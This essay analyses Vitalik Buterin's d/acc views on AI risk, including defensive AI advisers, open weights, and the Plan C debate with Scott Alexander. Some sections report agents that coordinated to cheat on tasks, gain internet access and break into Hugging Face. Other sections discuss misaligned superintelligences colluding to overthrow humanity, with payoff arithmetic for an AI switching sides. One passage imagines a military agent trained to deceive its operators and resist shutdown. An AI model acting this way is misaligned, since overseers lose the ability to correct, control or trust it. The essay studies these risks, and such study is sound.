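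AI can also weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had built an AI to undo the damage done by another AI, though believing a conspiracy theory is different from having a psychosis. Neither experiment tested an AI far more intelligent than the people it was talking to, or set a persuader against an adviser.

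Buterin doubted that everyone could have a defensive AI in time. He thought protecting a much smaller group might be enough, because everything important in AI 2027 happens within about one election cycle. In that time, the people who matter directly are politicians, civil servants, and programmers and other staff at some companies. In his experience, many of them were already comfortable consulting several AIs before making a decision.

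This could have helped in the scenario. The committee votes 6–4 to keep Agent-4 running, so an adviser that changed two minds would have reversed the decision. But with so few decision-makers, the persuader would also know whom to target. Officials answer to voters and shareholders, who would have no such protection and could replace anyone who seemed too cautious. The plan also fits poorly with d/acc's aim of giving ordinary people defences of their own.

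### Whether the weaker AI stays on the human side

Buterin's answers to hacking and persuasion both assume that some capable AI will work for people against a stronger one. Kokotajlo objected that in the darker ending of AI 2027, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. A personal adviser in 2029 might run on the user's phone and still be derived from the system it was supposed to watch. Another commenter, elifland, thought the more important question was whether people could at least tell a loyal AI from a disloyal one by 2028. If they could, the misaligned AIs would have to hide from them how to do it.

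Disloyal AIs might still fail to cooperate with each other. The researcher Lukas Finnveden thought several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one among them, would probably join forces, overthrow humanity and divide what they gained. A commenter, GideonF, replied that one of them might do better by siding with people. It could offer to defeat two other AIs in return for 80% of everything, rather than split the future three ways with them.

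Whether an AI should change sides depends heavily on the size of the offer. Suppose that three AIs acting together have a 90% chance of success and would share equally, so each expects 30% of the total. An AI that trusts people to give it 80% should change sides if the human alliance has more than a 37.5% chance of winning (0.30/0.80). If people offer only 20%, it should never change sides, because even certain victory would give it only 20%, less than the 30% it already expects. Finnveden doubted that humanity would credibly offer a large share. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thought any such deal would be fake, since people could not enforce it and the AI could betray them once it no longer needed them. He thought asking the AI for tools to verify its promise would not help, because it could sabotage the tools.

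AIs might also end up on the same side without bargaining. Abram Demski pointed out that even hundreds of AI companies would train their models with similar methods on similar data. If that gives the models similar faults, adding more of them provides less protection than adding models with different faults would.

### Agents that worked together

AI agents have already worked together in ways nobody authorised. Yudkowsky and colleagues described agents at OpenAI that coordinated to cheat on tasks and get internet access. Agents that the company was testing also broke into Hugging Face.

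The break-in is good evidence that agents can cooperate without a human telling them to. It also shows how weak real defences were in mid-2026, even at two companies with plenty of technical skill. It is weaker evidence for the alliance that Finnveden described. The agents all came from one developer, so they probably had fewer conflicts of interest than rival AIs would, and they did not need to agree on how to treat humanity. Buterin's defenders would be AIs from different makers with different users, and the break-in did not test whether such AIs would work together.

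Buterin's defence could also fail without any conspiracy, because it needs watchdogs that don't all make the same mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that an official consults three AIs, each with a 2% chance of giving dangerously bad advice. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 8 in a million. If half of each one's failures come from a flaw that all three share, the chance is about 1 in 100, more than a thousand times higher.

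Choosing advisers from different developers would help, but less than it seems if Demski is right about their training. Researchers could test Buterin's assumption directly by having one developer's AI protect a user from persuasion by another developer's AI, giving the protecting AI an incentive to stay quiet, and counting how often it still warned the user.

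## Where the essays place the danger: rogue AI, armies or a dominant lab

Since 2023, Buterin has feared both AI that is itself a threat and generals whose weapons obey every order. By late 2026, he was also worried about well-meaning companies that race to build superintelligence because they trust themselves with it. These dangers need different defenses. For example, an AI adviser that warns people about another company's AI helps only if that AI is the threat, and would do nothing about a general with obedient weapons. The table compares who causes the catastrophe in his main essays, how it happens and what he thought would help prevent it.

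| Essay | Who causes it | By what route | What would help prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | A superintelligent AI with goals of its own | It kills everyone, or people live on as its dependants | AI that extends human thought, and eventually a merger |
| November 2023 | A small ruling elite | AI surveillance and robot armies, which let it rule without public consent | Defensive technology that no central authority controls |
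| January 2025 | Armies, as the likeliest actors in a superintelligence disaster | They take risks, make mistakes and escape safety laws | Liability where courts can reach, and otherwise a soft pause |
| July 2025 | "Military-adjacent actors", or one AI far ahead of the rest | The leader turns hostile and nobody else can resist it | Slower progress, widely shared AI and stronger defences |
| November 2026 | AI companies that consider themselves the safe ones | Each races for a lead and treats the others as threats | Shared defences, open weights and oversight across borders |

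### The elite and its robots

Buterin feared both machines and people from the start, although the table could suggest that he moved from the first fear to the second. In the 2023 essay he described how surveillance already let authoritarian governments allow a protest, identify the participants and quietly go after them later. He also noted that OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with about 500 employees. He feared that the same techniques might let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, keep control of a country.

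He worried about war for a similar reason. A commander with robot soldiers doesn't have to persuade anyone that the war is worth fighting. Human soldiers sometimes desert or refuse to fire on a crowd, and rulers have to take that risk into account, but a ruler whose police and army were machines could ignore it.

Reducing one of these two dangers can increase the other. If researchers found a perfect way to make AI obey its owner, the danger of a rogue superintelligence would mostly disappear, but the dictator's robots would become more reliable. A central authority strong enough to stop every rogue AI might become the elite that Buterin feared, so he was reluctant to accept remedies that deal with only one of the dangers.

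### Why Buterin singled out armies

By January 2025, Buterin thought armies were the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligence. He wrote that over the past half-century of biosecurity, they had been willing to do "scary things" and had easily made mistakes. In 1979, for example, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. He also pointed to the rapid growth of military AI in Ukraine and Gaza.

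By naming armies, Buterin said more about who might build the dangerous AI but left open whether it would obey them. An army could cause a disaster with an AI that obeys it or with one it can't control, so the danger could still be misalignment as well as misuse. The Soviet army made its anthrax on purpose but released it on a Soviet city by accident. Similarly, an army might train an AI agent to break into enemy networks, and reward it for hiding its tracks, deceiving the people who look for it and surviving their attempts to shut it down. If the agent then treats its own operators the same way, that is misalignment, even though the army built it for war.

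Six months later, in *My response to AI 2027*, he called "military-adjacent actors" the primary source of risk. He expected them to push hard for exemptions from any treaty on AI hardware, and warned that the danger might increase if armies were the only ones still able to advance the technology. He also expected political pressure to tie any dominant AI closely to the military, which would make many alignment strategies less likely to work. Two probable reasons are that developers can't train a weapon to refuse to help kill people, as they can a civilian model, and that outside researchers can't test a secret system.

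There are also reasons to think an AI company is more dangerous than an army. Generals have a strong interest in weapons that do what they expect, and nuclear-armed states have so far avoided an accidental nuclear explosion, despite some close calls. The clearest examples of agents out of control in 2026 came from a company, OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face during its own tests. But an army would be much less likely to publish an account of such an incident, so the public record is a poor guide to which is more dangerous.

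"Military-adjacent" is also a loose term. It could mean arms manufacturers and intelligence agencies, or any AI company that sells a model to a defence ministry. A broader definition makes Buterin more likely to be right but less specific about whom to watch.

### The strike on Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility when an army uses AI. Maven, an AI targeting system from Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) covers press reports that cite American officials and blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

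Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

A thousand targets in a day is one about every 86 seconds. If 100 analysts had shared the work around the clock, each could have spent nearly two and a half hours on a target, but ten would have had about 14 minutes. So when someone says that a human made the decision, it matters a great deal how many people were checking and how much time they had.

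If the reports are right, no AI went rogue and nobody deliberately attacked children. The mistake would count as misuse only if commanders knowingly accepted the risk of it in return for speed. The case somewhat supports Buterin's view that armies make serious mistakes with new technology. It is weak evidence about superintelligence, because an analyst with an old map could have made the same error, and nobody has shown publicly that the AI caused it.

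### Whether people can turn the knob

Buterin's essays differ most on what happens after one AI pulls ahead. In 2023 he thought nothing could restore the balance among AIs once they had surpassed humans. In July 2025 he wrote that the leading AI's ability to eliminate everyone else is "a knob whose position is very much up for debate", and that people could act to change it.

He may have changed his mind. By 2025 he had spent much longer working out what defences people could build, and he expected the second-strongest AI to help install them. But he did not say he was withdrawing the earlier claim. He had been frank about other weaknesses in the 2023 essay, so one might expect him to have mentioned this one.

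The two claims also concern slightly different questions. In 2023 Buterin considered how far the leader would pull ahead. The knob is about whether the leader could destroy everyone else, which depends on both the size of the lead and how easy defence is. Air filters and secure software might protect people from a much stronger AI, as mountains protected Switzerland, so people could stay safe even as the balance of power shifted further against them.

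A different assumption about speed would explain more, because a lead widens only if growth is faster than exponential, as Buterin told 80,000 Hours. In the earlier example of such growth, the leader starts with 1.2 units of power and the follower with 1. If each unit of time is a year and the follower can hold out until the leader is three times as strong, the follower is safe for nine months. Defences that could withstand a tenfold advantage would add little more than three weeks. Sharing technology so that the follower starts at 1.18 would add about four weeks with the original defences. Under ordinary exponential growth, the original defences would hold indefinitely.

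The knob is easy to turn if progress is gradual and very hard to turn if there is an explosion. This agrees with Buterin's remark that longer timelines make his arguments more compelling. But even when he accepted AI 2027's fast timeline for the sake of argument, he claimed that the leading AI might not be able to win, so the conflict isn't only about speed.

Buterin left unresolved who would adjust the balance, and when. People can still correct an imbalance now, as Ethereum's users did. Governments could, for example, buy AI from several suppliers. Once AIs far surpass people, people would have to trust other AIs to maintain the balance. If the balance can no longer be adjusted from about that point, most of what Buterin wrote in both years can be true. But some of the defences he described in July 2025 would not exist until the scenario's late 2020s, when Agent-5 is already far ahead of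 everyone. The earlier claim still stands as an objection to those defences, and he has not answered it.

### What Buterin recommended in July 2025

Many people who worry about AI would agree with several of the policies Buterin drew from this argument. He still wanted to slow superintelligence, make AI laboratories more transparent and fund alignment research. But he cautioned that alignment research sometimes turns into work on making AI more capable, and he cited critics who think this happens with evaluations. For example, a test of whether an agent can do a month of research without help serves as both a public warning about such agents and a target for developers.

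Buterin disagreed with many of the same people about AI races. Some American laboratories argue that they have to beat China, and some well-meaning people join the leading laboratory so that the most careful company wins. Both assume that dominance makes the world safer as long as the right people have it. Buterin thought dominance was itself dangerous, because nobody would have countermeasures if the dominant AI turned out to be misaligned. In AI 2027's happier ending, humanity survives because the United States slows down at the critical moment, but he did not see how people would afterwards stop depending on a single superintelligent mind remaining aligned.

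An American official could reply that if the United States holds back, China may become the dominant power. Buterin's answer depends on the rest of his programme, because either a treaty would have to slow both countries or enough others would have to keep up with them that neither could dominate. If neither happened, restraint by one country would only change who was in the lead.

He also supported Public AI, an initiative for AI that serves the public and does not depend on a few private companies. It would spread the technology more widely and give the people who run infrastructure the tools to react quickly. Suppose a new model can find flaws in the controllers that open and close a city's water valves. If the water company has a comparable model, it can search for those flaws the same day. If it has to wait for a foreign supplier to approve its account, an attacker may find them first.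 A public model would help only if it stayed nearly as capable as the best private ones, which would be expensive, and a government that ran it might also use it to watch its citizens.

Buterin's preference for armouring the sheep over hunting the wolves was partly a response to the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might make it so easy to destroy civilisation that someone eventually would. Discussions of it often assume that the only solution is a dominant power that watches everybody. Buterin objected that this plan doesn't work in a world without such a power. If one country builds a global surveillance system for protection, its rivals have reason to feel threatened and arm themselves, which international relations scholars call the security dilemma. A powerful AI might also take over the system and use it to attack the people it was supposed to protect.

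### Open weights for attackers too

Buterin argued for open weights because spreading the technology makes it less likely that one actor will dominate. He thought defence was unrealistic "precisely in those worlds where one actor gets very far ahead". People who oppose releasing models often draw the opposite conclusion from their own doubts about defence, and want a careful developer to reach superintelligence before anyone else has dangerous abilities.

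An obvious objection to open weights is that attackers can download the same models. In July 2026 many large technology companies backed an open letter against banning open weights, and Anthropic responded with its own position. *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it had never advocated a ban but wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic warned that powerful models could help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks, and might have serious alignment problems.

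Iaso thought this amounted to a ban. Whether it does depends on what the test requires. If a model has to keep refusing dangerous requests after a stranger has modified it, a closed model may pass because its developer can prevent such changes. A strong open model would probably fail, since people can usually remove its safeguards with further training. If the test only measures whether the model has dangerous abilities, many open models could pass, but the most capable ones might not.

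The number of possible attackers makes the objection serious. If a billion people can run a model that helps design a deadly germ, and one in ten million of them would try, there would be 100 attempts. If each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. To reduce this to 5%, defences would have to lower each attempt's chance of success to about 1 in 2,000. Keeping the model inside one company would reduce the number of attempts, but everyone would depend on that company and on the government that can give it orders.

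The balance also differs between fields. A developer who downloads a bug-finder can repair a program that day, so wider access helps defenders a lot, even if some users are slow to install the repair. Defence against germs depends on equipment, such as filters in schools and offices, that takes years to install, while an attacker with a biology model may need only months. Releasing a strong model is therefore easier to justify for computer security than for biology, but a general-purpose model can be used in both fields.

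Buterin did not argue for releasing everything as fast as possible. He wrote that he would "definitely not go so far" as to call faster progress at the frontier good just because it was open source. His position would fit a delayed release, in which developers could give hospitals and software maintainers early access and time to prepare before publishing the weights. But a delay long enough to put filters in place might leave the public years behind, which would bring back the gap he wanted to close.

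By November 2026 Buterin was openly sympathetic to labs in China and elsewhere that release their weights. Critics call some of them "distillation attackers" because they train on the output of more advanced closed models. Buterin found it hard to take the label seriously. EconoTimes reported that he didn't want all such labs judged together, and that he thought their models could reduce the advantage of closed companies and give more people access to defensive tools. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks a large lead for closed American models makes new discoveries less dangerous.

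### Scott Alexander's Plan C

The same disagreement about dominance led Buterin to argue with Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027 and Plan A. Alexander's post *Against SURA* criticised a strategy he called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the strategy's supporters believe companies worried about alignment have a duty to stop even if others race on. They also want worried employees to resign and worried countries to ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever their rivals do.

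Alexander uses "Plan A" for any attempt at a global pause, including the AI Futures Project's proposal of that name, and "Plan C" for what people do if there is no such pause. He prefers Plan A but doesn't expect it to happen, so he thinks much of humanity's chance of surviving depends on Plan C going well. That requires the leading companies to care about alignment. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander fears that SURA would give up this chance to improve the odds of a pause, and perhaps fail to improve them.

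Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how good Plan C is. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would give humanity a 90% chance of survival. Suppose also that a campaign of resignations would raise the chance of a pause to 20%, but would lower the chance of survival without one by five percentage points because the most careful people had left. If the chance of survival without a pause started at 70%, the campaign would reduce overall survival from 72% to 70%. If it started at 20%, overall survival would rise from 27% to 30%. The campaign breaks even when the chance of survival without a pause starts at 50%. This is why Alexander connects SURA with the belief that alignment is nearly hopeless, at least during a race.

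Mowshowitz accepted that a pause probably won't happen and called this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubted that resignations would do the damage Alexander expects. He thought reasonable versions of SURA might help even under Plan C, in which case there would be no trade-off. He also thought anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

Buterin replied on 28 November. He summarised Plan C in four steps:

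1. Companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead over those that don't.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree among themselves to pause.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

He compared this with a post by the American entrepreneur Suhail, which he found domineering and jingoistic in tone. He thought Alexander's plan seemed wise and considered by comparison but was the same in practice. In both, powerful AI is dangerous and the good side should therefore build it first.

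His main objection came from Alexander's earlier essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, which called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric, since a bad person's punch hits as hard as a good person's. Anyone who relies on symmetric weapons can win only "by coincidence". D/acc applies a similar idea to technology. A lead in AI is a symmetric weapon because it gives power to whoever has it.

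Buterin also thought people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He quoted a Chinese podcast about the "block size war", a dispute over how much data each block of Bitcoin's ledger should hold. The podcast described tragedy as a collision between two sides that are both right. If most conflicts look like that from outside, a company's certainty that it is the good side is weak evidence that it is, because its rivals probably feel just as sure.

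According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin expected that if several companies adopted Plan C, each would treat faster work or weaker safeguards at the others as a threat. The companies would become more secretive and more selective about whom they trusted. They might then find it hardest to agree on a pause when the plan calls for one. He also questioned whether a company could align a powerful system at all, or keep control of it under the pressure of a race.

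He did not think promises to share the benefits solved the problem of power. He said the large AI laboratories' plans focus on their own countries and give people elsewhere no enforceable claim to the gains. People in Kenya or Peru, for example, could not sue the company or vote out the government whose generosity they would depend on.

Buterin suggested a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights between countries, so that no organisation had them all. If running the model required every part, each country would have a veto over it, with the same risk of abuse as the vetoes in his soft pause. EconoTimes reported that he presented SURA as one option for workers who consider their company's research too dangerous, alongside working entirely on something of social benefit or leaving quietly and with dignity.

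Alexander answered that his first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes this part of the reply. Alexander accepted that the companies might fail to agree, but didn't see why the better side should then surrender. He considers war evil and still would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons but would not ask one to do so while its enemies kept theirs.

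Pace offered different comparisons. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. A government that stopped the cartels would be unlikely to reward the citizens. In another, a person works at an AI safety company that switches to building a doomsday device, arguing that its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

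Alexander's comparison with Ukraine leaves out that a careful company's superintelligence might put everyone on Earth at risk, which a Ukrainian victory would not do by itself. Pace's comparisons include that risk but make it easy to forget that the competitor may finish its device if the better company quits. Whether the careful company should stay in the race depends on both. Suppose, for illustration, that its AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone and its rival's has a 40% chance. If the careful company leaves, the rival wins and the risk is 40%. If it stays and has a 60% chance of winning, the risk falls to 28%. But if its presence speeds up the race so much that each AI becomes 15 percentage points more dangerous, staying raises the risk to 43%, so the company should leave.

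Plan C also requires a long enough lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic is following a similar plan, which is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use its lead for alignment research, and then finish the job. The pseudonymous writer thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, but expects its lead to be less than a month. Even at Buterin's optimistic wartime rate, where one year of work is worth a hundred, a month would be worth only about eight years of ordinary research. Wider access to models would probably shorten the lead further, so the open weights Buterin is sympathetic to would be a drawback if Plan C turns out to be the only plan left.

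*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposed an option between stopping for good and racing to the end, in which a leading company stops its capability research on its own and resumes if the others don't follow. During the pause its staff would work on alignment and products, so the company would not have to fire them. Irving thought this would be easier to arrange than a joint pause, because the company could define the terms to fit its own teams. The proposal also answers much of Alexander's complaint about surrender, since a company that went first would lose only the time it spent waiting. But if CA23 is right about the size of Anthropic's lead, Anthropic could lose that lead by waiting a few weeks.
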